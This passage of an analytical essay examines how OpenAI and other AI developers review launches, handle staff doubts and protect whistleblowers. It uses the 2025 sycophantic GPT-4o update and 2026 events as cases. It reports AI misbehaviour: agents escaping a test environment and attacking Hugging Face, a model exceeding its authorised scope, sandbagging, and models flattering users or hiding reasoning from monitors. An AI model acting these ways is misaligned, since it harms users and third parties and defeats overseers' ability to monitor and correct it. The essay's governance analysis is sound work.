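
At the end of Klein's exercise, the project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan, but doesn't have to answer any item on the list, and nobody checks whether they have. In a launch review, this person would usually be the one under most pressure to meet the release date. The air-campaign team fixed its problem because developers taking part in the exercise already had a faster algorithm. An unexplained fault in a model's manner would take more work to fix, and Gandhi found no sign that a pre-mortem makes people more willing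 to do that work.

Timing also affects whether anyone acts on a pre-mortem. Klein puts the exercise at the start of a project, when changes are easier to make. The Alliance for Decision Education warns that people facing a deadline are more likely to avoid hard truths, so a pre-mortem on the eve of a chatbot launch would be badly timed. Developers could hold one before they combine separate changes into one candidate, and another before the A/B test, when there is still time to build a missing test.

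Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, recommend pre-mortems for government strategy but list several dangers. News of the exercise may leak to the press or Congress and weaken support for the plan. Some participants may use the pre-mortem to water the plan down or to drag out the process in a futile attempt to remove every risk. For these reasons, Miller and Rosenblum have run their own pre-mortems in government quietly, in a trusted group and "without a written record".

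An AI company has similar reasons to be careful, since a list of ways its product might hurt people could be used against it in a lawsuit. Secrecy probably also makes participants more candid. But without a record, a manager can forget an inconvenient item, and nobody can later check whether the doubters were right. A company could leave the discussion unrecorded and write down only the items that someone has agreed to investigate, with that person's name and a date. Dissatisfied participants would still need a separate right to object formally, because a pre-mortem doesn't entitle them to a reply.

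## Which safety bodies review a routine chatbot update

A pre-mortem can produce a good list of doubts, but someone with authority over the launch still has to act on it. At OpenAI, the obvious candidates are an internal group that advises on severe risks and a board committee. Both existed in April 2025, when testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update, but there is no sign that either heard about those doubts. The rules on which launches they review probably explain why.

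### Who advises, decides and oversees at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's published rules on severe risks from its most capable models. Such a document is usually called a frontier safety framework. The first version, released in December 2023, created a Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. The April 2025 version divides each decision among three parties.

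- The SAG, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads the test results and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend a launch, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or different conditions.
- The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains.
- The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the board can review decisions and demand reports. Where necessary, the board may reverse a decision or order a different course.

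The SAG has little independence from the person it advises. The chief executive or his delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. The framework does not guarantee that a member who disagrees with the chair will be heard by anyone more senior. It also lets leadership decide without the SAG and gives the group no power to "filibuster", or block a decision by prolonging discussion. By contrast, a NASA project that wants to depart from an agency-wide engineering rule needs the consent of an engineer whom the project manager neither appoints nor appraises.

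There is a good argument for the ban on filibusters, since a group that could delay a launch by never finishing its review would have a veto it didn't have to defend. But the framework could have banned endless delay and still required the chief executive to answer the SAG in writing when he rejects its advice. It requires OpenAI to document the SAG's reasoning and to publish the company's own reasons for major launches, but not to reply to the SAG.

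Employees have the right to ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. A tester with a doubt could use this right to find out whether anyone had considered the problem, but only if the SAG had reviewed the launch.

### Which launches the framework covers

The framework applies to any new or updated product that has a plausible chance of crossing a danger threshold, unless an earlier report on safeguards already covers the risk. A capability crosses the "High" threshold if it significantly increases the risk from an existing way of causing severe harm, and the "Critical" threshold if it creates an unprecedented way of causing such harm. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

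OpenAI gives four examples of launches the framework covers:

- every frontier model it plans to release
- agents that substantially advance what such systems can do, even if only employees use them
- significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers train it further
- incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

A footnote adds that a fine-tuned version of a model below the High threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures. In unclear cases, the SAG decides whether the framework applies.

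For launches within its scope, the framework tracks three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI systems that speed up AI research. A risk has to meet five criteria to be added to this list.

1. It is plausible, meaning that someone can identify how the capability would lead to severe harm.
2. It is measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
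3. It is severe, by the definition above.
4. It is new, in that nobody could have caused the harm in the same way, on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021.
5. It is instantaneous or irremediable, so that people feel the harm at once or nothing feasible could prevent it.

The second criterion deliberately excludes many unquantified concerns because the framework works by comparing test results with thresholds set in advance. But the criterion requires only that OpenAI be able to build a test, so a risk that nobody has measured yet might still qualify.

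Risks that fail the criteria can go on a second list, the Research Categories, where OpenAI tries to develop the missing tests. One of them is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in safety tests than it would in real use. This is a sensible way to treat a danger that nobody can yet measure well, but it sets research priorities and doesn't give anyone a way to question a particular launch. Sycophancy is not on either list.

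### The April 2025 update under these rules

OpenAI adopted this version of the framework on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began releasing the GPT-4o update. Based only on its text, the framework would have applied to the update as follows.

1. It was probably out of scope. GPT-4o was already on the market, and OpenAI had rated it below the High threshold. Only an unexpectedly large gain in capability would have brought a new version under the framework, and nobody has claimed that there was one.
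2. The SAG could have settled an ambiguous case, but somebody would have had to raise it. The testers were worried about the model's manner, which has no bearing on whether it had become better at hacking or biology.
3. If the framework had applied, the automatic tests would have covered the three tracked dangers. A model can become much more flattering without any change in those scores.
4. If the SAG had still advised against the launch, the chief executive or his delegate could have gone ahead, and the board could then have reversed that decision.

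OpenAI could not easily have added flattery to its list of tracked risks. The company could have built a test for it, and a chatbot could plausibly cause serious harm by encouraging the delusions of people who are already ill. But the severity of that harm is harder to judge. With 500 million weekly users, 2,000 deaths or grave injuries would mean one per 250,000 people, so an A/B test on 100,000 people would probably not include a single case. Nobody could say with confidence that the harm stayed below the severity threshold, or that it came near it.

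The fifth criterion is the clearest obstacle, because harm from sycophancy builds up over weeks and OpenAI was able to withdraw the model. The framework gives priority to disasters that leave no time to react, which is a defensible way to use a small group of senior people. OpenAI says its other safety work deals with less severe harms, but in April 2025 that work included no test for sycophancy.

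Under the rules, neither the SAG nor the SSC had to review the update, but either may have done so. OpenAI's two accounts of the episode don't mention either body. It is not publicly known whether anyone formally decided that the update was out of scope or whether people assumed so because it was one of many updates.

### Persuasion, and the rushed tests of 2024

Until April 2025, one of the framework's original categories was persuasion, a model's ability to change people's beliefs, which is somewhat closer to flattery than the risks it tracks now. OpenAI removed the category because it did not fit the new criteria. The company planned to address persuasion through the Model Spec, by banning the use of its products for political campaigning, and by investigating people who use them for propaganda. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

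Safety experts were divided over the new version, according to Fortune (2025). Several praised OpenAI for publishing it at all. Fortune also highlighted a clause that lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI can do this only if it says so publicly, judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and keeps its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

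Persuasion had already caused trouble at GPT-4o's first launch, in May 2024. In July, *The Washington Post* reported that the preparedness tests, which check whether a model could cause a catastrophe, had been squeezed into a single week. Some employees complained that OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. One member of the preparedness team told the paper that the tests were complete but had not been done in the best way.

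In September 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's safety staff had worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. It also reported that a later analysis found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standards for persuasion. The company's assessment, published in August, rated persuasion as borderline "medium", a level at which its rules then allowed a release. The launch may therefore have complied with the rules, but the staff learned the persuasion result only after the model's release.

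OpenAI probably would not have caught the flattering update even if it had kept persuasion on the list. The persuasion tests mostly measured whether a model's arguments shifted people's political opinions, and a chatbot that agrees with everything its user says may not shift them at all. The complaints of 2024 are still relevant because the release date limited how long testers had, even for the dangers OpenAI tracked most carefully. A concern outside the list was unlikely to get more time.

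### Lighter checks for updated models

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. When it announced the new framework, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the roles of the SAG, the chief executive and the SSC did not change.

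The new document deals with updated models more directly. When OpenAI releases one, it "may from time to time" run lighter tests to find out whether the model needs more safeguards or a revised safety report. For models under the EU's law, OpenAI must revise the report if further training or a serious incident undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. It also checks every six months whether its most capable models need a new report, but can skip the revision if a better model is due within a month.

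The word "may" leaves the decision to the company, and the lighter tests are still meant to detect severe risks. But the rule at least allows for the fact that an updated model can need reassessment even when nobody expects it to be more capable.

The 2026 framework also includes harmful manipulation, because the European code requires companies to consider it. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers to monitor users' activity after a launch rather than test models for manipulation beforehand. This is reasonable for propaganda campaigns, which appear as patterns across many accounts that no laboratory test would reproduce. If OpenAI took the same approach to a chatbot's manner, the public would encounter faults before the company found them.

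It is also unclear whether flattery would count as manipulation. The framework defines the risk as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives election interference as an example. A model that learned to please because users rewarded it has no obvious strategy. The framework's threshold for severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's. But the harm must come from a single incident, so damage spread over thousands of separate conversations might never qualify, however large the total.

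Uncertainty about the dangers OpenAI tracks leads to stricter safeguards. The company says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. It has published no similar presumption for cases where a tester suspects that something is wrong with a chatbot's tone.

### A test for emotional reliance

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that in October 2025 OpenAI began to treat one concern about the chatbot's manner, users' emotional reliance on it, as a safety risk. Clinicians helped the company define unhealthy attachment and how the model should respond to it. OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance to the baseline safety tests it runs before future releases.

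This happened about six months after the sycophantic update, a rough indication of how long it can take to turn this kind of worry into a routine test, at least under pressure from lawsuits and newspapers. The test applies to ordinary releases, so it covers many launches that the SAG may never review, but it covers only the conversations that the clinicians and engineers thought to include.

OpenAI has said less about how the test affects a launch. A tester would want to know what score stops a release and who can waive that requirement.

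### Who runs the safety tests

In 2026 OpenAI reorganised the staff who carry out these reviews. Its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July. The company then placed its safety department under Mia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would give safety engineers a say in launch decisions much earlier.

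In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report for the news site The Next Web and added that no single team now had a complete view. OpenAI denied the report the next day. A spokesperson said that the team still existed and that leaders for hacking, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. Constantin published the denial above the original article and admitted that she should have asked for comment first. ETV Bharat, which published *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), received the same statement.

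The two sides agree on most of the facts, including that senior staff in different teams now handle different dangers, but they dispute whether that still amounts to one team. None of the three subjects OpenAI listed covers how the chatbot behaves towards an ordinary user, so a concern about its manner would have to go to someone else.

Chen's argument for the merger has some merit, because problems raised early are easier to fix. But a safety department inside the research organisation also answers to people who want the research to ship. OpenAI has not described any protection like the separate funding of NASA's chief engineers.

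### Staged reviews and GPT-6.1 Astra

In November 2026 OpenAI explained how it now reviews its frontier models. A model goes through three stages: research in sealed-off environments, use by employees, and release to the public. It needs a safety review before moving to the next stage, and the evidence has to suit the access the model will have. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and gives the model no live internet access.

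The SAG "may" review the resulting decisions, and the SSC oversees them, but the account doesn't describe either body's involvement as compulsory at every stage. Because it was a response to the Hugging Face attack, the account concentrates on models that escape, deceive their monitors or exceed their instructions. It offers little help to someone who thinks a harmless-looking update has made the chatbot too eager to please.

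The guidelines OpenAI proposed in September for its safety cases have a similar focus. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover reinforcement learning but not the decision to deploy a model. Under one proposal, which resembles Toyota's andon cord, a training run would pause automatically and a person on call would be alerted when monitors detect something serious. The pause would depend on a monitor that detects particular actions, however, and a human tester could not trigger it.

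The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that dated largely from 2023. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) gave a similar account. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by mid-November, so the April 2025 text was still the best guide to what the SAG reviews.

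OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that it will hold back a finished model. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in November that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

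This was an expensive decision in a year of fierce competition, and it shows that OpenAI does not always put the release date first. But it is weak evidence of how the company treats unquantified concerns, because testers had seen the model do things it was not allowed to do and could presumably repeat the tests. OpenAI's agents had also attacked another company that summer, which made the possible harm easy to imagine. It is also not publicly clear whether the SAG recommended the hold, the chief executive ordered it or the SSC insisted on it.

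On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements for staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company as assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of the "employee-level" access that Altman had promised in September. The first assessments cover training and internal use, so any review of updates to the public chatbot will come later.

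The terms would also make it hard for the assessors to find a doubt like the one in April 2025, which was recorded mainly in a Slack channel. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's Slack and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

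### The board committee's power to stop a release

The SSC has a stronger position than the SAG because the company's managers do not control it. In September 2024 OpenAI said the committee would receive briefings on safety tests for major model releases and could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's powers firmer a year later, when OpenAI asked them not to oppose its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation would control the new corporation.

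The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Delaware's attorney general said the committee would be able "to oversee and review" OpenAI's technology development and to stop the release of a new product. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security questions, including decisions that involve the SSC, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.

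Delaware also wanted the committee's chair to be independent of the company. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that, within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the SSC's chair, must not sit on the company's board. At the time of the agreement, the chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The state must also receive advance notice of significant governance changes.

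The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not for Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the plan, still called the outcome a substantial improvement over OpenAI's first proposal. It called the rule about motives the most important of the 20 concessions. But Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because no one had seen it impose its values on the company.

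This is the most promising power at OpenAI for acting on an unquantified concern. The published terms don't require the committee to wait for a test to cross a threshold, and directors who must ignore profit should find it easier to act on a doubt. But the committee may not learn of a concern, because it has no published duty to review small updates and OpenAI has described no way for a tester to bring a doubt directly to it. Even if testers could do so, a part-time committee could not read every complaint, so someone would have to select the serious ones.

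The committee has not publicly stopped a launch, perhaps because managers hold back doubtful models before it has to, or perhaps because it rarely challenges them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, evidently did not think the new arrangements had solved the problem. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he blamed on a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

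### Other developers' rules

The other large American developers have similar frameworks. The table describes the versions they published in 2025. Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, so some details will have changed.

| Developer and framework | What triggers a review | Who decides | Do tone and personality count? | How staff can disagree |
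|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | A notably more capable model, judged by a fourfold rise in effective computing power or six months of accumulated fine-tuning | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | No | The company seeks staff feedback on its risk reports and accepts anonymous reports of violations |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | A model that reaches or approaches a "critical capability level" | Internal governance councils | Only if manipulation could cause severe harm | No procedure for recording dissent |
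| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Early tests that suggest a dangerous capability | Executive officers or their delegates | No | Existing channels for reporting concerns, with protection from retaliation |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | A frontier model that might enable a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack | A leadership team | No | No procedure for recording dissent |
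| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Tests for dangerous knowledge and for traits such as deception | Designated "risk owners" share responsibility for particular risks | Partly, through a test of whether the model lies under pressure | Protection for staff who report urgent dangers to the authorities |

None of these frameworks gives an employee who doubts a particular launch the right to a reasoned answer. Most offer a way to report a broken rule, but a tester with a vague doubt usually has none to report. The frameworks also leave out most of a launch review. A company can test for flattery under other policies, as Anthropic did years before OpenAI, so a "no" in the fourth column means only that the senior safety body doesn't have to consider the matter.

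OpenAI considers whether each update is a big step, so a series of small ones might never trigger a review. Anthropic's rule on fine-tuning would help with this. Under its 2025 policy, six months of small changes since the last full assessment were enough to trigger another. A developer could apply the same rule to tone by comparing a chatbot's manner every six months with a much older version, rather than only with the last one. This would make it easier to see a gradual drift towards flattery, like the one that made the late-March version of GPT-4o seem acceptable. Google DeepMind's category for manipulation might also bring an update under review, though it covers only severe harm in high-stakes settings.

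### Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve OpenAI's most capable models before either company released them. This requirement gave it more power on paper than the SAG. Its history suggests that disputes arise over which launches need approval.

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to prevent a wider release. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that some had included an early version and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

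Keach Hagey, a journalist who wrote a book about Altman, describes a second dispute, over an upgrade called GPT-4 Turbo. By her account, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers thought the model did not need to go before the board. Murati checked with the head of the legal department, who did not know where Altman had got that impression, and she made sure that the board reviewed the model. The review took place because a senior executive checked the claimed exemption, and a tester without her access would have had no one to ask.

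## When the internal answer fails: reporting channels and the OpenAI dismissals of 2026

A tester who doubts a launch and gets no answer may turn to the company's channels for reporting wrongdoing. The law often protects people who use these channels, but it gives much less protection to someone who merely thinks a launch is a bad idea. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who accused the company of punishing them for speaking out and for working with outsiders, which OpenAI denied.

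### Disagreement and wrongdoing

A dissenter thinks a decision is mistaken, so a senior person needs to weigh the arguments, and both sides may still hold reasonable views afterwards. A whistleblower thinks somebody has broken a law or a company rule, so an investigator needs to find out what happened and compare it with the rule. Some objections combine the two, as when Michael Peck questioned both the NRC's judgement and its compliance with its own rules at Diablo Canyon.

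A concern about a chatbot's manner is usually only a disagreement. Few laws limit how much a chatbot may flatter its users. OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited sycophancy, but a model that breaks that rule is a faulty product, and a manager who launches it after misjudging the evidence has not committed misconduct.

Staff at AI companies have complained about this gap for years, mostly with larger dangers in mind. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* quotes a June 2024 open letter in which employees called ordinary whistleblower protections "insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

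### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

The letter followed a scandal in May 2024, when Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped these clauses and released most former employees from them. In October it became the first leading AI developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that none of the other companies it assessed had yet published a full policy.

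OpenAI's current *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 2026, separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct includes fraud, harassment and intentional breaches of AI safety rules. A safety concern is any good-faith belief that a model or product could harm customers, other people or society. The listed examples include misleading outputs and gaps in the launch process, so the testers who doubted the GPT-4o update could have raised a safety concern if they thought flattery might hurt somebody. OpenAI also encourages employees to speak up about something that "feels off", the phrase its testers had used.

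OpenAI handles misconduct reports and safety concerns differently. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, assigns an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. It prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary meetings about research and launches. If that fails, they can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. Compliance then consults experts and may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation, and the policy sets no deadline for it. OpenAI tells the employee when the review has ended but does not have to give reasons.

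Compliance's review is also limited to whether the right people made the decision and had enough information. In April 2025, Compliance might have found that the right executives had seen the test results, heard the testers and decided to launch, then closed the case without anyone looking at the model's answers. A good reviewer might instead have asked whether the executives could have had enough information when nobody had tested for sycophancy. The policy allows either outcome, and the launch could go ahead during the review.

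OpenAI has a reasonable case for keeping these concerns out of formal investigations. An investigator who questions colleagues about a launch treats them as suspects, when they may only have weighed the evidence differently. The company also warns employees that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong. But honest disagreement still needs an answer, and OpenAI's policy gives dissenters less of one than NASA's or the NRC's procedures do.

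*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), is the most detailed outside review of the policy. AIWI is a non-profit that advises insiders at AI companies, and it had sent OpenAI its criticisms of the earlier, three-page version. It judged the new version the most comprehensive at any leading AI developer and found that OpenAI had wholly or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. But it still found no right of appeal and no direct path to the Safety and Security Committee, and it could not tell how independent Compliance is from lawyers, personnel managers and executives. OpenAI also publishes nothing about how often people use the channel or what happens to their reports.

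Safety frameworks do not fill these gaps. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and they often could not tell who had the final decision or a veto. Most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already named, and a tester's unease may be the first sign of such a risk. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may do more than it writes down.

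### What the law protects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Its whistleblower rules cover employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. A developer may not retaliate against them for doing so if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a "catastrophic risk".

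The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. As in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the harm must come from a single large incident, which excludes the gradual effects of flattery. The incident must also involve a model that helps someone make weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. The designers who judge a chatbot's tone may not count as covered employees, though AIWI thinks OpenAI opened its anonymous channel to all staff.

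Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken. Every quarter, they must share reports and responses with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. AIWI found no explicit commitment to the monthly updates or the quarterly sharing in OpenAI's policy, which promises one update within 30 days for misconduct reports. OpenAI may do both in practice, but employees would not know that from the policy alone.

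If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, SB 53 requires the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. California's general whistleblower law covers far more workers, but it protects them only if they reasonably believe that someone has broken a law or regulation.

The European Union's whistleblower directive requires faster and more definite replies. Companies with 50 or more workers must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgment. If the person who reported then suffers a reprisal, the employer has to justify it. The directive protects reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields, and the EU's AI Act extends that protection to reports of breaches of the act. OpenAI tells European staff that they are protected even when it is uncertain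 how a law applies. Since the AI Act bans some seriously harmful manipulation, a European employee might be able to report a concern about flattery under it, though with difficulty.

Elsewhere in the United States, the protection is patchier. The Supreme Court has held that the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal finance law, does not protect whistleblowers from retaliation if they report only inside their company. A bill to protect AI whistleblowers nationwide had not passed when AIWI reviewed OpenAI's policy in January 2026. Illinois's SB 315 instead requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check that they comply with its rules on safety frameworks. The auditor may find that a developer has broken a promise, but has no duty to reply to an employee.

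Lawmakers have some reason to leave ordinary disagreement unprotected. If every objection to a launch counted as whistleblowing, a company could hardly dismiss anyone who had objected to one. As a result, the strongest protection goes to people with evidence of a crime, while someone who feels uneasy about a model's manner has little beyond the company's promise not to retaliate.

### How OpenAI came to dismiss three researchers

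Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak co-led a paper, with Wang as a co-author, arguing that developers should preserve their ability to read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of what followed.

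In summer 2026 staff at several AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal Slack channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and others at the company had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it with him.

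Korbak was meanwhile the technical contact for the outside inquiry that METR and Redwood carried out, with Greenblatt's help, into OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. He had objected internally that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, who oversees safety at OpenAI, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

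On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their Signal messages to disappear. A week later the company summoned the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

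### Two accounts of the dismissals

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and an advisory council on the company's mission. They urged the company to keep its models' reasoning readable, continue working with outside safety organisations and protect open discussion among staff. They denied leaking to The Information and said they had acted in good faith under the norms of the time. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, Balesni claimed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

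OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express reprinted in full. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. They praised the three for challenging ideas and agreed that the industry should commit to keeping models monitorable. They declined to give details because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

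The researchers say that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason and put none of the reasons in writing. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports what they wrote on X. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Korbak said the reason was how he communicated with METR. Wang said she was dismissed for opening an executive's e-mail. She had received access to the inbox for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and says she reported the mistake at once.

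OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator. It told The Wall Street Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, that its use was not the only reason for the firings, and that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

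OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three researchers mishandled or who received it. Nobody outside the company is known to have checked its findings, and disappearing messages may have left no record that could confirm or refute them. The public evidence therefore can't settle the dispute. Retaliation is plausible because OpenAI dismissed the three soon after they had argued openly with management about access and model design. But the leak had given the company a separate reason to investigate, and it called in other people too. Both sides may have been sincere, with OpenAI believing it had found a breach of trust and the researchers believing they were following its norms.

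The rules made such a clash more likely. The policy that protects people who raise concerns also lists using "non-approved communication channels" as misconduct. A company with valuable secrets needs such a rule. But Korbak's job included building trust with outside investigators during an emergency, and by the researchers' account, OpenAI was still writing its procedures at the time. Korbak has since asked companies for clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors, which would help both sides.

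The dispute probably affected other employees, whatever the three actually did. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He is an interested party reporting what others told him, and OpenAI says that critical debate happens there every day. Even so, employees who cannot find out what the three did wrong cannot be sure of avoiding the same mistake, and may stay quiet, as some people working on Starliner did.

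These researchers were also in a stronger legal position than a chatbot tester would be. Their worry about models that humans can't monitor comes close to SB 53's category of evading control, and they could argue that their jobs made them covered employees. If they brought a claim under that law and showed their warnings contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to produce its evidence.

Other employees went public by resigning or signing letters. In July more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies called for slower AI development, an idea that Wang had named "pacing". Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic days after METR published its Hugging Face findings, and warned publicly that some researchers thought AI might wipe out humanity. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed pacing soon afterward. The resignation may not have changed their minds, since several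 other things happened in those weeks. But staff could easily conclude that resigning publicly gets a faster response than objecting internally, and a company that loses its doubters this way also loses their knowledge of its models.

### What the outside assessors may see and publish

The assessors who began work at OpenAI in November 2026 could in principle hear concerns that managers had dismissed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers four organisations, each with its own subject and terms. The table draws on that announcement, the assessors' statements and the terms Mowshowitz collected.

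| Assessor | What it examines | Time and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
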